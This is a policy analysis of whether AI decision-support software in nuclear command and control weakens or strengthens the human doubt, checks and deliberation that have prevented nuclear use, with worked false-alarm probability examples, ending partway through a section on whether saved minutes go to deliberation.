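# Whether AI Decision Support Erodes the Human Friction That Has Prevented Nuclear Use

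## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where software advises

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. In several Cold War crises, people inside these systems doubted a warning, stalled or refused, and many writers credit this human friction with preventing nuclear use. Armed forces now want AI decision support, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. Analysts disagree about whether it would reduce this friction.

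The effect of decision-support software on human friction depends largely on which stage of the launch decision it informs. People who use a program that sorts radar tracks have different powers to slow the decision than people who use one that ranks targets for a president.

### The always/never dilemma

Every nuclear state wants a command system that ensures its weapons fire whenever a legitimate order comes (assured use) and never fire by accident, by mistake or without authority (assured restraint). Strategists call the conflict between these goals the always/never dilemma, which the political scientist Peter Feaver examined in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that the United States formally requires both.

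The two halves conflict because most things that make a weapon easier to fire on a legitimate order also make it easier to fire on a bad one. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) gives an example from each side. A leader who fears a surprise attack can give lower commanders, in advance, the ability to use nuclear weapons. The state then answers an attack faster, but fewer people stand between a frightened officer and a launch. If the leader is more afraid of unwanted use, they can put every movement of the weapons under close central supervision, which guards against a rogue or mistaken launch but gives an enemy more time to destroy the arsenal or kill the few people able to release it.

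Hardware has the same problem. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Arceneaux reports that the United States offered the technology to Pakistan, which turned it down because it feared the Americans would use it to disable Pakistani weapons. Britain also declined it and relied instead on the professionalism of its armed forces.

Assured use is easier to measure than restraint. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, that puts a number on the reliability of command procedures as well as the reliability and accuracy of the weapons. It is hard to see how restraint could be tested in the same way, because false alarms grave enough to strain it are rare and no two are alike. A command could quickly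 notice that its ability to fire had fallen by a few per cent, yet have no comparable way to measure a loss of caution.

### From sensor to launch

The American decision chain begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Another system combines the readings so that officers can judge whether an attack is under way. It relies on what officials call dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, defines as the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Glare that causes a false infrared reading should not affect a radar. The check takes time, though, because a ground radar cannot detect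 a missile until it has climbed above the horizon.

If the warning appears genuine, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer) and other military leaders. They describe and assess the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can choose one of those plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to draw up another. To order a launch, the president gives identifying codes from a personal card, the "biscuit", and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. STRATCOM then sends it in Emergency Action Messages to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry it out.

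The president alone decides whether to launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

Missiles fired from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast perhaps half that. For a president to fire before the warheads land, detection, assessment, the conference, the decision, the order and the launch must all fit into that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. If the other steps take ten minutes, a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight leaves five. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness."

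Those minutes matter because of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. American planners usually call it launch under attack. They kept the option during the Cold War because a massive Soviet strike might have destroyed the missiles in their silos or cut the links that carried the launch order. Presidents have never been obliged to use it. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines can survive an attack on American territory, so a president can wait, absorb the attack and retaliate later.

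Critics of the prompt-launch option want to abolish it. They point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. They may well be right about most presidents most of the time, but their argument assumes the signal will still look ambiguous when it reaches the president.

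Many nuclear decisions would not be made under this time pressure. A conventional war might escalate over days, or a president might consider using nuclear weapons first, which American policy has never ruled out. Missile detection would matter less in such a crisis. The leader would rely more on judgments about the enemy's intentions and on the options the staff had prepared, and there would be time to argue over both.

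Other nuclear states arrange the chain differently, and Arceneaux sorts them by when leaders give operators the physical ability to fire. Under delegative control, operators have this ability even in peacetime. Under conditional control, they get it early in a crisis, and under assertive control, only late in one.

Arceneaux places Russia in the conditional group. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must act together to authorise use, but early in a crisis Russia would probably move warheads from twelve central storage sites to bases and remove technical locks. North Korea appears to follow the same pattern, though there is no sign that its weapons have locks, and its doctrine favours striking first. China has long practised assertive control, storing warheads apart from missiles and having a political commissar release them only on the leadership's instructions.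 A force kept this way cannot launch on warning, whatever its sensors detect. However, Arceneaux was describing established practice, and China may not handle its newer silo-based missiles this way.

### Four kinds of friction

Doubt about the data arises at the start of the chain, among the operators and analysts who must decide whether a reading is a missile or a fault. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computerised warning of American missiles to be false and did not alert his superiors (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

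The process has procedural checks at several points, including dual phenomenology at the assessment stage, the president's identifying codes, the locks on the weapons, and Russia's requirement that three officials act together. These checks work even when nobody has doubts, which makes them more reliable than Petrov's hunch but less adaptable.

The leader and the others on the conference have time to deliberate before an order is given. The last stage at which someone can refuse to carry it out is among commanders and crews. Writers often associate such refusal with Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet officer aboard a nuclear-armed submarine in 1962.

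American designers build checks into the warning stage but try to remove friction from everything that follows a valid order. Officers must obey legal orders from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service thinks officers who doubted an order's legality would be more likely to consult the president, and perhaps get the order changed, than to refuse outright. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that officials are highly confident their people would carry out a president's order, and that crews train extensively for it. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, added that nuclear states have worked to avoid depending on one person who declines to turn a key because the warning looks fake.

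A general can still slow a launch order by asking the president to clarify or narrow it, and when there are only ten minutes to decide, a few questions may be the only friction. But in the American system, most of the room for human hesitation comes before the order, in how people interpret a warning and how long they spend on it. Advisory software would also be used at this stage.

The forms of friction also depend on one another. In the conference, the president hears an assessment and has no practical way to check the sensor readings behind it. If every doubt has dropped out of the briefing before it reaches the president, ten minutes of deliberation will do little good, because even a slow, careful leader who is unwilling to fire will have no basis for questioning the warning.

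### What counts as decision support

Software can take part in nuclear command at several levels, though people often argue about "AI in nuclear command" as if it were one thing. McGuire objects to the slogan "no AI in NC3" as "profoundly wrong" because he expects large benefits in early warning and wants to draw the line at the decision to use the weapons. Separating the levels makes it easier to see what he and his opponents disagree about.

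| Level | What the software does | Example | Decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers an event | Flags a hot exhaust plume in satellite data | Only if it also sorts or filters what people see |
| Data fusion | Combines several sources into one picture | Matches a satellite track with a radar track | Yes |
| Assessment | Estimates what the picture means | Gives the probability that a launch is an attack | Yes |
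| Recommendation | Proposes or ranks responses | Ranks the options open to a president | Yes |
| Automatic action | Carries out a response without a person's authorisation | Releases a weapon when set conditions hold | No |

The detection row is hard to classify because much of detection has long been automatic and new software need not involve AI. In September 2025 an American missile-warning squadron accepted new data-processing software for its satellites. Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, said the software improved speed and accuracy but did not describe it as AI. By contrast, Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing a machine-learning tool in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, that the need grows as sensors become more sensitive and produce more false tracks.

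A filter of this sort counts as decision support, even though it seems routine and recommends nothing, because it determines which tracks the operator has a chance to question. Nobody may ever look at a track it discards, and a false track that gets through looks more credible for having passed.

Assessing a launch takes more than fusing sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) distinguishes between detecting a launch, which AI may do well, and judging whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. A launch might be a test, a satellite going into orbit or the start of a war, and the heat of the exhaust will not always show which. Software could still help with narrower parts of the judgment. Agahi mentions comparing an infrared signature with those of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns in sensor readings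 that suggest a broken instrument.

Software that recommends options would take on some of the work that senior officers now do. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, Admiral Richard Correll, now the head of STRATCOM, said that his advice on using strategic forces would take into account factors including the president's objectives, the posture of the force, and the consequences of using it or not using it. Vaddi suggests that AI could recommend options in the middle of a war, for instance by identifying targets that matter little to the president's aim or that an earlier strike has already destroyed. Software can also shape the options long before any crisis. If planners use it to write the printed plans in the football, it can influence the president's decision even when there is no computer in the room.

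Automatic action falls outside decision support because no person makes the decision. Two common terms mark this boundary. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorises it, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a person intervenes. Neither term describes how carefully the person considers the decision. A person with formal authority may still approve whatever the system recommends, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

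### What armed forces had adopted by late 2026

American early warning in 2026 is semi-automated. Software helps detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret its output, as Agahi describes. Beyond that, the public evidence points to modest adoption. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work was under way, such as using AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. It had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

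STRATCOM's commanders sound more eager about AI. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. At the command's annual symposium, Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among its current modernisation work, as Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, likewise describes AI as already used to maintain the warhead stockpile and in some components of NC3. None of this contradicts Scharre and Depp, because the work a commander mentions in a speech can be real and still have a low priority.

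There is still a lot of room to add decision-support software. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from 2025 through 2034, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "advanced decision support technology" among the possible improvements.

The most detailed public description of what the Pentagon wants from such software comes from just outside the nuclear field. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, invited proposals for a tool to identify space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. DIU wants the result displayed within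 five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It also asks for confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of each piece of data's source.

The tool would give operators readable displays and send other machines a direct feed to drive automated command-and-control workflows. DIU wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", which range from full human authorisation to none.

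DIU's description of this project on space and missile threats does not mention nuclear launch decisions. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in missile defence, where operators must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors. DIU was requesting prototypes, with proposals due on 24 September, so the project is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but does not establish that it has such a system. It is relevant to nuclear warning because both involve satellites, radars, short timelines and an operator who needs to know what is coming. The confidence scores and data records in the specification would give a doubtful analyst something to question, but its machine-to-machine feed would leave the analyst out.

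Software of this kind can influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. The Arms Control Association argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence work also shapes what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis, and may give them false confidence in those beliefs. If so, the low priority that Scharre and Depp describe is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence analysis and planning, and both inform the conference at which a president would decide.

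Outsiders know much less about the other nuclear states. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but how each military is integrating AI is, in Vaddi's words, "obviously a well-kept secret."

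## The case that AI advice weakens restraint

A government that promises to keep a human in the loop usually means that a person will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase historically also meant having people "verify and analyze the information" from the command system and deal with technical faults. Some analysts fear that states will keep the promise about the final decision but hand the verifying and analysing to software. A person would still give the order, but would be less likely to recognise a false warning.

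Peter Rautenbach, a researcher on emerging technology and nuclear deterrence, gave one of the fuller versions of this argument in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022). He worries less about a machine that breaks down than about one that keeps running and gives leaders "faulty but seemingly accurate information", which he thinks could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". He put his conclusion in the title of a later article, *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe* (2023).

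Saltini and Pan (2024), two researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that errors can spread undetected through connected systems whether or not a person makes the decision. They write that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless a state can also keep the chance of an accidental launch below a set limit.

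In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams applies the argument to leaders. She says AI is already used in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so it can influence how leaders detect threats, read warnings and weigh their options. If they rely on AI-generated assessments, it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean. Past safety reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that human judgement remains central, and she doubts that either assumption still holds.

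*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, argues that decision-support software raises the risk of nuclear escalation more by "undermining the conditions needed to exercise human input" than by removing people. The paper covers software outside nuclear forces, but its reasoning applies at least as well to software that handles nuclear warnings.

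These writers all claim that a person can keep full authority over a launch and still lose the means to question a warning of attack, but they do not all want AI kept out of nuclear command. Rautenbach expects it to reduce some errors caused by anger, fear and prejudice, and blames rushed integration more than the technology. In 2020, SIPRI similarly warned about premature adoption.

### A hypothetical false alarm

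In this hypothetical case, neither side has launched a missile during a tense week between two nuclear states, but one side's early-warning satellite records five bright points above the other's missile field. They are low sunlight reflecting off high cloud.

A duty officer who sees the raw satellite data reports a probable fault, for several reasons. All five points come from one satellite, and a second satellite looking from another angle shows nothing. The points lie along the edge of the Earth's night side, where a low sun often causes glare, and they do not move as climbing missiles would. The radars show nothing either, though that means little so early in a missile's flight. Five missiles also seem strangely few for a surprise attack.

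Now suppose the same officer has a decision-support system in place of the raw data. Her display shows a probable launch of five missiles, with 94 per cent confidence and three supporting sources: the satellite track, an intelligence summary that mentions unusual activity at the base, and a program that compares the enemy's current behaviour with past patterns. But all three trace back to one patch of glare, because a language model wrote the summary partly from an alert that the satellite software had issued ninety seconds earlier, and the pattern program used the same alert as an input.

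The officer can still suspect that five missiles are too few for a real attack, because the display shows the number. Her other doubts are harder to form, because she cannot see the angle of the sun, the lack of movement or the second satellite's empty readings. She might find these details in the source records, if the system keeps any, but she has only a few minutes and no particular reason to look. If she objects, she has only a hunch to weigh against a precise figure and three sources that agree. Her superiors have even less basis for doubt, because they receive only the figure.

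### Six routes to weaker restraint

The fused display in this case influences the officer by selecting what she sees, even though it recommends nothing. SIPRI distinguishes descriptive systems, which organise data, from predictive systems, which estimate what may happen, and prescriptive systems, which recommend a response. It argues that all three affect decisions. The layout of a screen or the wording of a text summary can lead someone towards an escalatory conclusion even when the software proposes no action. Too much information can have a similar effect, because a leader who cannot read it all will depend heavily on the summary. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

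Software can also shape a decision long before a crisis begins. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, imagine a wargaming program in which a pre-emptive strike is the best option in six simulations out of ten. The planners who ran it may let that result influence how they judge a real threat, although it reflects only the program's assumptions.

AI advice could also weaken restraint through its confidence scores. Nazir and Imtiaz contrast Petrov, who knew how his satellites worked and how they could fail, with an official who learns from a deep-learning model that a launch is 94 per cent probable but cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning. A single percentage combines how closely the data resemble an attack with how good the data are, so excellent readings from several sensors could produce the same score as one poor reading that happens to fit the pattern.

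Asking the software for its reasons may not settle the matter. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, the cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin (2025) points out that programmers do not write a machine-learning system's reasoning as explicit instructions, so people have to infer it. Messmer (2025) adds in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that operators may have too little time or information to challenge a neural network's wrong answer.

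Shared error is the most serious problem for the formal checks. Dual phenomenology works only if the two kinds of sensor are unlikely to fail together. Saltini and Pan describe an event tree, a diagram of how an accident could unfold, that starts with software generating false threat data. A backup system may correct the error, or an operator may catch it by checking the original warning data. If both fail, the false threat becomes the basis for strike recommendations.

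The danger depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose there are three, and each misses one false alarm in ten. If they are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same faulty output, a false alarm that gets past one may get past them all, and the rate rises towards one in ten. The two arrangements would look the same on an organisation chart. Lin's reminder that AI cannot create facts that were not there also applies, because software can turn one observation into three reports without adding any evidence.

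People may also lose the skill to object. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* likewise credits Petrov's decision to his understanding of the limits of machine analysis. An officer who has only worked with fused assessments may never learn what glare looks like in raw data. SIPRI lists this loss of skill among the limitations of military AI. Parke (2023), a campaigner for nuclear abolition, cites the psychologist John Hawley's conclusion that people are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems and stepping in when necessary. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, blames naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its operators.

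Officers can lose the standing to overrule an AI system even if they keep the skill to judge its advice. Once the system has a better average record than the officers who use it, an officer who overrules it will need a very good explanation, and she may fail to persuade anyone even if her doubt is correct.

Responsibility can move to the machine without anyone deciding to move it. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, SIPRI's Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) fear that operators will gradually mistake the software's suggestions for their own independent judgement. A related danger is that the officer trusts the software, the general assumes the officer has checked its output, and the president assumes the general has. Keating sees an intelligence error from the 2026 war with Iran as an example of the limits of human oversight.

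Finally, software may leave fewer people between the sensor and the leader. Every analyst who handles a warning has a chance to stop it. Kania suspects that another officer in Petrov's seat might have trusted the system and reported an attack. With several analysts in the chain, the outcome depends less on who is on duty. A machine-to-machine feed like the one the Pentagon wants for its space and missile threat tool would shorten that chain.

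The routes remove different kinds of friction, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | Friction it removes | What would show it happening |
|---|---|---|
| The display frames the facts | Doubt about the data; the leader's deliberation | People with the same facts but different displays choose different responses |
| One score conceals weak sources | Doubt about the data | Officers react the same way to a high score whether the sensor data behind it are good or bad |
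| Sources share an error | Procedural checks | A fault planted in one input makes supposedly separate sources fail together |
| Operators lose skill or standing | Doubt about the data | Crews without the software miss faults that earlier crews caught, or superiors dismiss more of their objections |
| Responsibility shifts to the machine | Doubt about the data; deliberation; refusal by commanders | Users open the source records less often as they gain experience, and each believes someone else checked them |
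| Fewer people handle the warning | Doubt about the data; deliberation | Fewer people have both access to the evidence and the authority to question it |

In the United States, this argument applies least to refusals to carry out a launch order, because missile crews receive the order without the satellite data behind it. AI advice is more likely to affect a senior officer who might otherwise have asked the president to wait.

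### Why rare events make the problem worse

Nobody can test AI on millions of real nuclear attacks, the way a company can test it on real cases of card fraud. Rautenbach notes that there are extensive records of older missile launches, but newer missiles may require simulated data, and there is almost no data from real offensive nuclear use. Messmer adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so a system that learned from other kinds of emergency may miss or misread the signals. Even AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which takes a more relaxed view of the danger, accepts that no training data exist for fighting nuclear wars.

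Real examples are scarcer at some stages than at others. Engineers can train a detector on missile tests and space launches, and they can use physics to predict accurately where a missile will land. SIPRI thinks AI is much less reliable at inferring intentions from actions, a task for which there are almost no real examples.

A model may give no sign that an input is unfamiliar. An image classifier trained only on dog breeds has to label a cat as some breed of dog, and it may do so with high confidence. Rautenbach cites a system that had consistently beaten Atari games until researchers added one or two random pixels to the screen. That example dates from the 2010s, and today's models are far more capable. But they still can't be tested on real nuclear attacks, so this part of the argument is less dated than the examples.

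Simulated data can also distort a confidence score. Suppose developers train a model on simulated alarms, half of which are attacks, and its scores are accurate on those alarms. A score of 94 per cent then means that the evidence is about 16 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm. If only one real alarm in a thousand is an attack, the same evidence makes the probability of an attack about 1.5 per cent. If a severe crisis raises that share to one in twenty, the probability is about 45 per cent. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the true share, but no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack from which they could estimate it.

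States must also decide how much evidence should trigger a warning. Su and colleagues point out that states fear false negatives, meaning real attacks that the system misses, and that this fear may push them to adopt AI faster and more widely. It also gives them a reason to set the threshold low, which makes them more likely to be able to use their weapons when needed but causes more false alarms.

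A long record without serious false alarms is less reassuring than people may suppose. If such alarms occur at random and at a steady rate, twenty years without one is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of about one every seven years. Those twenty years would still lead the people using the system to trust it. Officers would have seen it handle thousands of tests and satellite launches correctly, and new recruits would never have known it to fail. When the first serious error came, probably in a crisis unlike anything in the training data, they would have little practice at disbelieving the system.

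### What the argument must assume

The argument assumes that human doubt helped prevent nuclear use. If other safeguards would have kept the Cold War false alarms from leading to a launch anyway, losing the doubts of a few officers would be less dangerous than these writers fear.

The argument also depends on people overtrusting the software more often than they undertrust it, which is not obvious. Saltini and Pan warn that operators may distrust a system entirely and hesitate when speed is critical. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who expects opaque AI to create doubts about a system's decisions in an emergency. Such doubts would add friction, though they would also make it less certain that nuclear weapons could be used when ordered.

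The case also makes an assumption about how armed forces install the software. Most of the six routes pose less risk if the officer keeps the raw data beside the fused assessment and has time to compare them. Messmer, who shares many of these worries, thinks AI in early warning could reduce the risk of escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide.

Above all, the argument requires that misplaced trust do more harm than better software prevents. The comparison depends on the pass-on rate, the share of false alarms that officers report upward as real attacks. Suppose an old warning system produces 20 false alarms in a decade and officers pass on 5 per cent of them, so that one reaches the leadership. New software cuts the number of false alarms to four, but officers trust it so much that they pass on half, and the leadership receives two. If they passed on less than 25 per cent, the leadership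 would receive fewer than before. More generally, new software increases the number of false reports reaching the leadership only if the pass-on rate rises by a larger factor than the number of false alarms falls.

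## The case that AI advice strengthens restraint or leaves it intact

Some defenders of AI decision support answer the worry about misplaced trust by arguing that better analysis would expose false warnings sooner and give leaders more reason to wait. Others think no leader would let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however good its advice. The first claim depends on error rates and how officers respond to them, and the second depends mostly on politics.

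### What better analysis could catch

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) think AI could reduce nuclear risk if states implement it properly, though they also warn at length about automation bias. They expect AI to improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient. A state confident that it would detect a surprise attack and survive it has less reason to fire early.

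Most of the detailed claims concern false alarms. Agahi describes a Northrop Grumman filter for false missile tracks that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Such a filter could reject glare on a cloud, which does not climb like a missile, before an officer had to decide anything. Agahi also points out that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Software that detected a faulty sensor would therefore address a known source of error.

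Software could also give a doubtful officer better evidence. In the hypothetical false alarm, the officer saw a score of 94 per cent but not the angle of the sun or the second satellite's empty readings. A different program could show her both, along with a warning that low sun often causes glare in that position. She could then show her superiors evidence for her doubts instead of reporting only a hunch.

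The effect of AI advice on restraint depends heavily on what designers choose to display. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. If the alert reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion that may be wrong.

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. But he also describes a false alarm in November 1979, when someone inadvertently loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that officers would expect in a real attack, so an AI that judged only those data would almost certainly have reported one. A filter can reject glare because glare and missiles produce different readings, but it can't reject an error that produces the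 same readings as an attack.

AI might also widen a leader's options. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that AI is more useful for mapping the ways a crisis could develop than for predicting how it will. He thinks AI analysts could examine millions of scenarios, where human staffs examine a handful. A president with this analysis might know of several responses between a massive launch and doing nothing.

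A longer list of options is the least convincing of the claimed benefits, because it does not necessarily favour waiting. The added options may include a limited nuclear strike that looks manageable. Lin thinks AI is better suited to tasks with measurable outcomes than to recommending courses of action, which often requires complex judgement. By that standard, rejecting false tracks is a more promising use than ranking a president's options.

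Lin also suggests uses for AI that are unrelated to warnings. The United States continuously evaluates the people who work with its nuclear weapons for problems such as drug misuse or security violations. AI could flag items in these evaluations for human review and help confirm the identity of anyone seeking access to a weapon. Both measures would guard against unauthorised use but would not help an officer looking at a false alarm.

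### What a lower false-alarm rate buys

A hypothetical example shows how much a better filter could achieve. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 in each alert window, a fixed period in which the sensors either raise an alarm or do not. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one window in 1,000. If a window lasts a day, there would be about one attack every 270 years and one false alarm every three years, or just under.

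In 100 million such windows there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, or about 1 per cent. In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the prior chance of an attack, d is the chance of detecting one and f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack.

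If new software cuts false alarms tenfold and still detects 99 per cent of attacks, there are about 10,000 false alarms alongside the 990 real ones, so the share that are real rises to only about 9 per cent. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described the same problem in automated warning systems generally, where even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold gives mostly false warnings if the danger is rare enough.

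A leader who understood these figures would have good reason to wait under either system. The better software helps by making alarms less frequent, but it slightly weakens the case for waiting once one sounds, because that alarm is nine times as likely to be real.

The result also depends heavily on the prior, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that estimates of it may be "fuzzy". A low prior seems reasonable for an attack without warning in peacetime, but a severe crisis might raise it a hundredfold.

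| Prior chance of attack per window | Share of alarms that are real, old software | Share that are real, new software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 per cent | About 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 50 per cent | About 91 per cent |

In the crisis case, an alarm from the new software would be hard to dismiss, although about one in eleven would still be false.

The calculation assumes that designers use the whole improvement to reduce false alarms. They could instead lower the threshold for an alarm and miss fewer attacks. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting (2007)* notes that designers typically favour low thresholds, and fear of missing an attack gives states a reason to do the same.

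### When fewer alarms mean fewer false reports

A rise in the pass-on rate could cancel the tenfold improvement. If officers pass on 5 per cent of false alarms under the old system, the chance that one reaches the leadership in a given window is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 5 per cent, or 1 in 20,000. If they pass on 50 per cent under the new system, the chance is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 50 per cent, which is also 1 in 20,000.

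With f₁ and f₂ for the old and new false-alarm chances, and q₁ and q₂ for the old and new pass-on rates, the earlier condition for fewer false reports becomes

q₂ / q₁ < f₁ / f₂

If officers pass on 5 per cent of false alarms, that rate can rise at most twentyfold, to 100 per cent. Software that cut the number of false alarms by a factor of more than 20 would therefore reduce false reports even if officers passed on every remaining alarm.

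The more alarms a warning system already screens out, the more protection it could lose. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American figures for 1977 to 1983. Alarms in that period led to 999 missile display conferences, the first step when one sensor system reports a possible attack. Only six threat assessment conferences followed, a step that normally requires a second kind of sensor to agree. No alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

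About 0.6 per cent of alarms therefore got past the first stage, and that rate could rise more than 160-fold before every alarm got through. But much of this filtering came from the second sensor, so it would continue even if officers trusted new software, unless the software also undermined that separate check.

The break-even calculation is useful for predicting results only if the software and the officers make their mistakes independently. A false alarm that gets past the software must be no harder for an officer to recognise than any other. That may well be untrue. Suppose officers would pass on five of 100 false alarms because those five look most like attacks. New software rejects 90 of the 100, but those five are among the ten it lets through, so the officers still pass on all five.

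The pass-on rate has risen from 5 to 50 per cent, but the officers have not become more trusting. The software has only screened out false alarms that they already dismissed reliably. It will reduce false reports only if it also catches some of the alarms that would have fooled them.

Officers may also change their behaviour as alarms become more reliable. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. People in such experiments tend to respond about as often as the alarms are true. If warning officers did this, they would pass on about 1 per cent of alarms under the old system and 9 per cent under the new one, and almost all of the tenfold improvement would disappear. The participants were not trained officers, and real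 nuclear alarms are true far less often than any in the experiment, so the result suggests how officers' behaviour might change but not by how much.

Barrett and colleagues' model produced a similar offset for a different reason. Fewer false alarms raised its estimate of the chance that a threat assessment conference would lead to one involving the president, because the statistical method had fewer past cases from which to conclude that such a step was rare. This shows that a system with fewer false alarms provides less evidence about how people handle its mistakes, not that officers become more credulous.

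False alarms and pass-on rates may also rise together in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command quoted in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement*, NORAD (the joint American and Canadian warning command) in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and treated positive indications from any two as grounds for high confidence. In a tense period the intelligence might already count as positive, in which case one false sensor reading would be enough for high confidence. A pass-on rate measured in calm years or a peacetime trial of new software would therefore understate the danger.

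In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz is more hopeful about trust. He expects people to rely on a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as its accuracy warrants. He suggests that slight distrust of an effective missile-warning algorithm could be a useful hedge against automation bias. That distrust could also lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false warning.

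### Whether saved minutes go to deliberation

Better analysis might help even if it only produces the same verdict sooner. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for a leader to think more deliberately. Vaddi made the same point on ChinaTalk, suggesting that a president might use the time to consider whether to attack or ride out the incoming strike.

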